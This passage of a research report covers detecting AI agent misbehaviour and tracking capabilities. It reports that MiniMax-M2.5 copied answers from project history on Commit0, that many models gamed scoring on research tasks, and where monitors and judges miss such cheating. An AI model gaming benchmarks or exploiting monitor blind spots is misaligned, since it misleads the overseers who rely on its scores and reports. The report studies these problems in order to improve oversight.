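In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent receives a real software library with most of its code removed and has to write the missing parts. OpenHands, which develops open-source programming agents, includes Commit0 in its public comparison of models and publishes the full record of every run. Zhong and colleagues compared the records of 15 models and noticed that a cluster of commands for reading the project history was far denser for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the others. They read some of these actions and saw that the agent had found the original code in the history and copied it.

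Neubig (2026) explains in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that the benchmark had included each project's full history. OpenHands removed the history from the set-up and ran the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Run time before | Run time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
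| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight successes to three, and each of the other models lost two. Neubig takes the smaller drops as a sign that those models had also used the history to some extent. That may be right, but a difference of two tasks out of 16 could also be ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the repair, whereas it would probably have slowed down if it had been saving time by copying. The evidence about MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because the researchers saw it copying, its score fell by more than half, and its run time nearly quadrupled.

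The scores before the repair would have misled anyone tracking progress between MiniMax models, because M2.5 appeared to solve twice as many tasks as M2.1. After the repair, the two models differed by a single task, assuming there were 16 tasks. Comparing their actions showed that much of the apparent gain in capability was a change in behaviour.

Other benchmarks built from old public code can leak answers in the same way. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reran two benchmarks related to SWE-bench after removing the project history and blocking most network access, since an agent might otherwise look for the fix online.

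### How much reading the tool saved

Compared with reading a group's actions in random order, Hodoscope reduced the number needed to reach the first misbehaving one by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench. The number needed in random order depends almost entirely on how common the misbehaviour is. On Commit0, where Hodoscope made its only new discovery, 17.3% of the actions were cases of copying, so it could save little reading.

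These figures also assume that the reviewer already knows which group to examine. On Commit0, a reviewer who did not suspect MiniMax-M2.5 might have had to look at the top actions of all 15 models. This would still be far quicker than reading 18,503 actions, but slower than a rank of 1 suggests. The rank also shows only where a misbehaving action appears on the list, and a reviewer who reads that action might still think it routine.

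Zhong and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the average rank of the first misbehaving action.

| Version of the method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
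| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Comparing groups, the study's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two cases, the copying formed such a dense cluster that a map of the one model's actions led to it almost as quickly. Comparison helped a little more on Commit0 further down the list, where the first 20 actions included an average of 5.6 cases of copying with comparison and 3.7 without it.

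Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, probably because the raw commands contain many project-specific words. The good results with older language models suggest that the method does not need a summariser as capable as the agent it examines.

OpenHands' new scores back up the Commit0 finding, although OpenHands had suggested and supported some of the experiments. No outside team appears to have repeated the measurements of reading effort.

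### Rare actions and distinctive ones

Flagging rare actions, a common way to look for unknown problems, would have worked poorly for finding the copying on Commit0, because copying made up more than a sixth of MiniMax-M2.5's actions. A monitor that used the model's own runs as its baseline would have classed copying as normal.

Zhong and colleagues tested a related approach with HDBSCAN, a standard method for finding clusters. They clustered the other groups' actions, then ranked the examined group's actions by how badly they fitted those clusters. The first misbehaving action came at rank 4 on Commit0, 20 on ImpossibleBench and 87 on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench result is three times worse than random order, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best setting for each benchmark.

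This approach compares groups, but it treats a single odd action the same as a habit. Agents do many odd things only once, and most of these mean nothing. Hodoscope prioritises actions that are common in the examined group but rare in the others.

### Giving the discoveries to automated judges

Once a person has identified a new kind of misbehaviour, an automated judge can look for it in every run. To test this, Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map to a judge's instructions. The judge already had instructions to look for cheating and a rule that changing the tests was never acceptable.

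The researchers used AUC to measure how well each judge's suspicion scores separated cheating runs from honest ones. The examples raised it from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.679 to 0.712 for GPT-4.1. They made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano, whose AUC went from 0.905 to 0.907.

GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest judge, did worse with the examples. Its AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of cheating runs it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples made it focus on particular patterns, which weakened its broader judgement. They tried only one set of six examples, so a different set might have worked better.

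The strongest judge was already good at recognising cheating on ImpossibleBench without any examples, but changing a test is an obvious form of cheating, and the instructions mentioned it. Reading a project's history with "git log" is harder to judge because it is often legitimate.

### When every group misbehaves

If all groups misbehave equally often, the density difference is zero. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) suggests that this can easily happen. In that study, 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks without being told to cheat. Every model gamed the scoring on at least three tasks, for a total of 105 cases. The rate was 30.5% for one type of task and 2.9% for the other, and the task explained much more of the variation than the model did.

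In one of those tasks, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Comparing the models with each other would have shown little, but comparing that task with others might have revealed the problem. Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench test used the second kind of comparison, with one model and two sets of tasks. Reviewers who do not know what they are looking for would be wise to try both kinds of comparison.

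Related models may be especially likely to share a fault. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that ten programming agents could be identified from their working habits, and that similar models, or models trained on one another's output, had habits more alike than their benchmark scores suggested. Comparing a model with a close relative is therefore a good way to spot small changes, but it tends to miss habits that both models inherited.

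### Single events and harmless differences

An action that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster. Reading a sample of runs doesn't solve this problem. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many clean records a tester needs before concluding that a flaw affects fewer than 5% of them. With an automated scanner that catches half of all cases, the tester needs about 120, because if the flaw affected 5% of records, the chance of finding nothing would be (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹²⁰, or about 5%. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss an attack that an agent attempts once in 10,000 runs.

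A list-based scanner can check every run for a danger that somebody has named. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four known types of benchmark flaw, including accidental access to the answers. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, and reading runs at random would probably have missed some of these problems. The scanners also overlooked some cases, and their accuracy varied between benchmarks. The Commit0 flaw would fall under access to the answers, so this kind of scanner complements Hodoscope once a flaw is known.

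Most differences between agents are probably harmless. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, searched 27,803 runs by 80 models for habits that were stable across tasks and distinguished one model from another. Of 318 measures of actions and language, 79 met their criteria. Newer models planned more explicitly and used less social and emotional language than older ones. Differences like these could show up on a map of actions, and a person would have to recognise each as a matter of style. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many of the red areas they examined were harmless, so it is unknown how much work such false leads create.

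Zhao and colleagues also had to remove the effects of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Two groups that used different harnesses might differ on a Hodoscope map even if they ran the same model.

### From groups to one system over time

All three Hodoscope tests compared models or tasks at roughly one time, rather than comparing a system with its own past. But the released *Hodoscope* package can group runs by any label, including a version or date, so a developer could give an old and a new version the same tasks and look for actions that had become more common. If the developer compared records of everyday use instead, a red area might reflect a change in what users asked for rather than a change in the system.

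Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, tested a method closer to a baseline over time on 656 runs of Claude models. It used clean runs to establish the normal number, order and variety of tool calls, then flagged runs that departed from this pattern. On well-defined tasks, the company reports that every flagged run had misbehaved. The method failed on vague tasks, and a known 30% slice of misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared the outputs. The source, a short description of a conference talk, gives little detail about the runs.

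In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis follow changes in the text files that guide an agent's behaviour. They use labelled examples of edits to learn how a given trait appears in them, then score new edits for that trait. The method can track one agent as people, or the agent itself, revise its instructions, but somebody has to choose the trait first.

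*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, unlike Hodoscope, needs no comparison group, so it could describe misbehaviour that every model shares. It uses language models to build categories of behaviour from the runs, and stops when further analysis adds nothing new. On six collections of runs, it recovered 73–91% of the types of failure that human readers had named and found additional patterns. People would still have to decide which patterns are a problem.

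*Insights Generator* (2026) can search for patterns with or without labelled groups, and it proposes patterns and checks them in separate steps, much as Pope and colleagues did with written answers. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a program that aligns one run with a reference run and marks the steps where the two differ. Such a comparison could reveal a single event that would never form a cluster, if the reference run did not contain the same event.

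## Following a model's abilities when the tests keep changing

An athlete's haemoglobin reading means the same thing in the first sample and the fortieth. A long record of an AI model's abilities would also need the same test each time, but AI tests eventually become less useful. Models reach the top score, or the questions leak into training data, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Sometimes people find errors in the questions or the answer key. In each case it makes sense to replace or repair the test, but the new scores then cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

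Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that each replacement test is harder than the last and its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so there is no long-term trend to draw. MMLU is a set of roughly 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects that the best models eventually mastered. Its lead author helped to write a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam launched, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the new exam is clearly harder than MMLU, but that it is difficult to say how much harder.

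FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was saturated fourteen months after its launch. The research institute Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, on which the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

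The correction can hardly explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but it could easily distort a smaller one. Suppose a model solves 43 sound problems in a set of 50 and fails the seven faulty ones. It scores 86% on the full set and 100% without the faulty problems, although the model has not changed.

Leaked problems can also raise a test's scores while faulty checks lower them, so the total can look reasonable even though both distort it. SWE-bench Verified is a checked selection of the bug-fixing tasks described earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI's audit of this test found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions.

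### Putting different tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to join the broken records together. They adapted the standard model of test-taking from the first section, but estimated the difficulty of a whole test instead of a single question:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Models far above a test's difficulty all score close to 100% and models far below it all score close to zero, so each test separates models only within a limited range of capability.

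A model that takes two tests links them. In this invented example, the older model A has taken both tests, while model B has taken only the new one.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 12% |
| Model B | not tested | 50% |

Suppose α is 4 for both tests and the old test has a difficulty of 1.0. Model A scores 88% on the old test, so C − D is 0.5, because σ(4 × 0.5) is 0.88. A's capability is therefore 1.5. On the new test A scores 12%, so C − D is −0.5 and the new test has a difficulty of 2.0. Model B scores 50% on the new test, so B's capability is also 2.0.

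B is half a unit ahead of A, although it never took the old test. The formula predicts that B would have scored σ(4 × 1.0), or about 98%, on that nearly saturated test, and its lead would have appeared as ten percentage points.

The result depends on α. If α were 8 for the new test, the same scores would put both the new test and model B at about 1.75, and B's lead would be half as large. Scores from two models are not enough to determine α, so Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together, from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. They left out models with results on three tests or fewer, because these provide few links between tests. Only the differences between values matter, so they used an older test, WinoGrande, to set the zero point and the unit.

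On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The calculation didn't use release dates, but the capability of the best models at each time still rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

Scores near the top or bottom of a test are a poor basis for linking it to other tests. With α at 4, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.01 units, or about a week of progress at that rate. A rise from 1% to 2% corresponds to 0.18 units, or about four months. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests because most models score low on a new test. FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of the hardest in their analysis, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed it nine months later. Overestimated difficulty might partly explain this, and so might fast progress.

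The single number summarises the scores reasonably well. On tests with more than 25 results, the formula's predictions accounted for an average of about 71% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.71). When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping tests at random, the yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the repetitions.

They also looked for signs that developers had prepared their models for particular tests. They estimated capability twice, once from tests whose results leading developers had published and once from tests those developers had not reported. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but chance could easily explain a gap of that size.

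The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to continually updated data. It uses a more convenient scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores about 150.

### The acceleration of 2024

Putting many tests on one scale makes it possible to check whether progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues found much the same on their own scale. They fitted two straight lines without fixing in advance the date at which the slope changed, and the fit placed it in April 2024. The gain was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after, which is 1.95 times as fast. This fell just short of the doubling they required to declare an acceleration.

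Ho and colleagues tested the rule on artificial data. When they doubled capability growth, the rule usually detected the change within two or three months, provided the data were only moderately noisy. When they left growth unchanged, it still flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the rule never missed a real acceleration, and one seemed as likely as not beforehand, a flag would have about a 28% chance of being false. They recommend treating a flag as a reason to investigate.

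Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves for AI progress, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. The best curve was the one with the smallest prediction errors.

Progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures studied: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon (a measure based on task length, described below) and an index of mathematics tests. For these three, the best description was one straight line for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models was about two to three times as steep.

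The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests as a reason that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but also notes that WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Some mathematics tests also contribute to both the Epoch index and the mathematics index. Progress in these subjects almost certainly sped up in 2024, but several other curves fitted nearly as well, so the size of the change is uncertain. It is unclear whether progress also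 sped up in abilities that are harder to check.

### METR's changing measure

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, compares models across many years in a different way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working.

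A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, even though it is expressed in fixed units such as minutes and hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring was wrong. The table shows how this changed the time horizons of some models that had already been measured.

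| Model | Original version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nobody had changed these models, so the differences came from the measurement. If METR had tested GPT-5 only on the original tasks and an identical model only on version 1.1, the second model would have seemed more than 50% better.

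Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 877 days later, the horizon grew about 26-fold on the original tasks, doubling roughly every 188 days, and about 61-fold on the new ones, doubling roughly every 148 days. Across all the models METR measured from 2023 onwards, using the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Someone who saw only the new trend might have concluded that AI progress had recently sped up.

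METR prevented this confusion by publishing both sets of results. But it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its record, partly because some were no longer publicly available and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software around them. It kept the original estimates for models from before 2023, so the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days even though the recent trend had changed.

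METR had also switched to new software for running the tests. To separate the software's effect from that of the changed tasks, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. When METR compared success rates task by task, it found a statistically significant difference for only two models, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better with the old software. It concluded that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the overall change.

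A measurement can change even when the tasks and the model's answers stay the same. On 25 February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described a mood close to panic over METR's latest result, for Claude Opus 4.6. Six days later, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, the part of the calculation that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A user who recorded the figure in February and again in March might have thought the model had become worse.

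The next difficulty was saturation. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of these; the rest are estimates. If a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, and the 50% point can lie beyond the longest tasks. A few lucky or unlucky runs could then move it by hours. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

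In its progress report for February 2026, METR called version 1.1 "nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. As of mid-August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed no models added since. METR published summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but the time-horizon record had become least precise for the most capable models, which safety researchers most need to follow.

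### A forecast as the baseline

Even with a perfect test, the baseline for AI models usually has to be a forecast, because developers intend each model to do better than the last. On the Epoch index, for example, GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November. Gemini 3 Pro was a clear improvement on GPT-5 but almost exactly on trend, since a rate of 15 points a year predicts a gain of about 4.2 points in the 103 days between the two releases. This isn't an independent test of the forecast, because Epoch AI used models from the same period to estimate the trend.

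The passport's adaptive limits can be modified for this purpose by putting the forecast in place of the athlete's average:

forecast ± 2.58 × √(u² + s²)

Here u is the standard deviation expressing uncertainty about the forecast, and s is the usual scatter of models around the trend, including measurement error. Suppose a model scores 150, the forecast for its successor a year later is 165, u is 2 and s is 3. The 99% limits are then about 156 and 174, so the successor could beat its forecast by nine points, or more than seven months of progress, without being flagged. Measurement error alone can be large. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress.

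Narrower limits would require a better forecast, and the choice of curve matters as much as the precision of the data. Faster growth will eventually cross the upper limit if the baseline is a straight line, but not if the baseline is a curve that already bends upwards to predict that growth. Ho and colleagues tested a straight-line forecast from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and found that it would have slightly underestimated growth over the following year. A monitor with wide limits might not have flagged what most analysts now regard as a major change in how developers build models.

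In November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which used a departure from trend as evidence. Its main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

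METR's estimate depended on which models it could see. It was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit one sudden step at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. An outsider who follows only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months after the developer could have.

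According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the apparent acceleration would be a return to the normal rate.

A departure from the forecast doesn't show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very uncertain about that number. It needed staff interviews and internal data for these conclusions, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried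 by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

### What an overall score can miss

A model's overall score can match its forecast exactly even when one ability has changed a great deal. If an index were a plain average of 38 tests, a jump from 10% to 60% on one of them would raise it by only 1.3 points, and slightly weaker results on a few other tests would cancel that out. The Epoch index is not a plain average, but it has the same weakness because it uses a single number to represent everything a model can do.

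This is a serious gap for the dangers that developers name in their safety frameworks. Only one or two of Ho and colleagues' 38 tests concern hacking. The main one is Cybench, and most models in their data scored low on it, so the fitted curve is uncertain. A model could have become much better at breaking into computers without any visible effect on its overall capability.

Observers can recover some of this information from scores that differ from the formula's predictions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability suggested. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on programming and Google on images. They also cite an analysis in which two numbers explained most of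 the variation in scores. The first was close to overall capability, and the second was high for models good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

A monitor could therefore track the gap between the predicted and actual score on each test as a separate marker. Suppose a new model has a capability of 2.0, exactly as forecast, and a hacking test has a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 4. The formula predicts a score of 12%. If the model scores 60%, its overall result is on trend but its hacking ability is far higher than expected. A monitor that checks 38 gaps for every release will find some large ones by chance, so it would need a correction like the one Pope and colleagues applied to their descriptions. Even then, this approach can reveal a new ability only if somebody has already written a test for it.

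### Models that write new tests

One way to look for untested abilities is to have a language model invent the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) assign one model the role of scientist and another the role of subject, though the same model can play both. The scientist proposes a task and a way to score it, and the subject attempts the task. The scientist then uses a record of earlier tasks and results to propose something different, which encourages it to move into new areas instead of writing more versions of the same puzzle.

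The researchers tried this method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas where the tested model did surprisingly well or badly. People judged samples of the work in surveys, and their judgments mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

The surveys are good evidence about the scoring, but they cannot show how many abilities the search missed, because nobody has a complete list to compare its results with. One way to estimate this would be to train a model in an obscure skill, then see whether a scientist that knew nothing about the training discovered it. Pope and colleagues did something similar when they planted personas and counted how often their method recovered them.

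A scientist model can also test only what it can think of and grade. It might easily invent a new kind of word puzzle, but it would have more trouble writing a fair test of an ability it lacks. A task that needs weeks of work or access to real computer networks would be expensive to run thousands of times. If the subject model refuses a dangerous task, it scores zero even though it might have been able to complete the task.

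Automatically generated tasks provide a baseline only if the developer also gives them to earlier models. If the scientist writes different tasks for every release and only the latest model attempts them, the monitor can list that model's successes but can't tell which abilities are new. If the latest model passed 60% of the tasks in some area and its predecessor passed none, the difference would point to a new ability, even if the overall index was on trend.

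Giving the new tasks to old models would also help with worn-out tests, because each model that took both old and new tasks would link the two sets. This works only while the old models can still be run. METR had to leave some models out of version 1.1 because they were no longer publicly available, but a developer that kept frozen copies of its own models could test them again whenever someone thought of a new ability to look for.

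## How many false alarms a broad profile raises

A developer that wants to catch unanticipated changes has to measure many things, because it can't know in advance which will change. Each added measure can raise more false alarms. The developer can reduce the number of alarms that arise by chance, but it will also get many alarms from real changes that nobody minds.

### The arithmetic of many measures

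Suppose a profile contains 200 independent measures, each with a specificity of 99%. If a new release behaves exactly like the old one, each measure has a 1% chance of raising a flag, so the release produces two false flags on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The developer can set stricter limits but will then miss more real changes. To hold the chance of any false flag near 1%, each measure may flag an unchanged system about once in 20,000 comparisons. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the limit must rise from 2.58 standard deviations to 4.06. A real change of three standard deviations would cross the looser limit about 66% of the time, but the stricter one only about 15% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for profiles of other sizes.

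| Measures | False flags per unchanged release, at 1% each | Chance of at least one | Limit that holds this chance near 1% | Chance of catching a change of three standard deviations at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 2.58 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 3.48 | 32% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% | 4.06 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 20 | almost 100% | 4.57 | 6% |

More data can restore the lost sensitivity. The standard deviation here is how much a measurement varies by chance, and it shrinks when the developer averages more runs. With about 2.2 times as many runs of both versions, the same change would be about 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance of catching it at the stricter limit would return to 66%. A developer willing to pay for the extra runs can therefore have a broad profile with few flags raised by chance.

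Real measures are rarely independent. If a model happens to write shorter answers in one set of runs, dozens of measures may change together. Unchanged releases still average two false flags each, but the flags cluster, so more releases have none and a few have many. Fifteen flags may therefore have a single cause, and a reviewer should check for one before treating them as separate evidence.

### Three kinds of unwanted flag

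Suppose the developer compares 200 measures on each of five releases, and 10 of these 1,000 comparisons involve a real change of interest. With 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it gets 6 true flags and about 10 false ones, so about 38% of the flags are real. If it used the stricter limit without adding runs, it would get almost no false flags but would catch only about one of the 10 changes.

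This calculation assumes that every unwanted flag is due to chance. Some instead mark a real but harmless change, such as ChatGPT mentioning goblins more often. Others mark an intended improvement, such as a higher mathematics score after the developer trained the model on mathematics.

Stricter limits and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remove only the flags raised by chance, because a real change still produces a surprising measurement even if it doesn't matter. When Pope and colleagues applied the procedure to their comparison of a model before and after reasoning distillation, 108 of 135 descriptions were still statistically significant.

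Extra runs make harmless changes more visible too. Suppose a harmless change shifts a measure by a tenth of a single answer's standard deviation. With 100 answers from each version, the difference is 0.1 × √(100/2), or about 0.7 standard deviations of the comparison, which is below any sensible limit. With 10,000 answers from each version, it is about 7.1, well above even the limit for 2,000 measures.

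The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm, so a developer who ignores every change below a certain size could miss harmful ones. Rotalinti and colleagues, reporting the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, warn that a minor change in a medical AI system can have serious consequences, while a seemingly large one may not matter clinically.

Intended improvements are easier to handle because the developer can forecast them before it tests a release. The developer should still examine improvements it did not forecast, as Rotalinti and colleagues advise for medical systems. MiniMax-M2.5's high score on Commit0 looked like an improvement until researchers found that the model was copying the answers.

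### Repeated runs of an unchanged system

All these calculations depend on how much each measure ordinarily varies, which a developer can find by running the whole profile repeatedly on one frozen version. The developer can also use repeated runs to check the stated false-alarm rate. Comparing 20 fresh runs of an unchanged system with its baseline on 200 measures gives 4,000 comparisons. At a stated rate of 1%, about 40 should raise a flag. If 120 do, the true rate is closer to 3%, and each unchanged release will produce about six false flags instead of two.

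The developer can also use repeats to account for measures that move together. For each run, the developer records only the largest departure among the 200 measures, then sets a limit that 5% of these departures exceed. The chance of any false flag is then about 5%, however the measures are related. But with 20 repeats, only about one departure would exceed the limit, so setting it reliably takes hundreds of runs.

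Alarm limits that nobody has checked in this way can fail badly. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset of adults' incomes, with no change in the data. One common detector, the population stability index, divides records into bins and measures how much the proportion in each bin has changed. At its usual alarm limit of 0.2, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each daily batch had 50 records. With 200 records per batch, it raised false alarms on an average of 1.6 of the 30 days, and with 300 it raised none.

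Small batches fill the bins unevenly by chance. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the index averages about 9 divided by the batch size even when nothing has changed. For a batch of 50 records, that average is 0.18, which is already close to the limit.

An alarm limit that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) simulated a monitor that tracks whether a medical model's error rates differ between insurance groups. They planted a shift in each of 48 runs and tried three alarm limits, expressed as multiples of the normal variation.

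| Alarm limit | Shifts detected (of 48) | False alarms | Average delay for detected shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 59 | 1,800 patients |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 27 | 3,000 patients |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 11 | 3,400 patients |

The strictest limit removed about four fifths of the false alarms and missed only three more shifts, probably because most of the planted shifts were large. But the model scored nearly twice as many patients before the alarm. The errors also depended heavily on which of three random versions of the simulated patient data was used. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one version and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. Because the data were artificial, the rates are weak evidence about real hospitals, but the variation is a good reason to set limits using data from the system one intends to monitor.

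The repeated runs should therefore include the kinds of variation that will occur during monitoring. Twenty runs on one afternoon would show how much a language model's answers vary, but not the effect of different servers or a different mix of users. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the women attending the two screening services it studied varied substantially from week to week, which made drift hard to detect. An agent's baseline also needs to be renewed as its stored memory changes.

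Simulation can partly replace repeated runs. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored two commercial chest X-ray products on past images from two NHS trusts. For each finding a product could report, such as a possible abnormality, they simulated 5,000 records with no change. They set one limit for reporting the finding too often and another for reporting it too rarely, each with a false-alarm chance of about 5%. A product with 20 findings would have 40 limits and raise about two false alarms on average over the study period.

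### Counting alarms in medical AI

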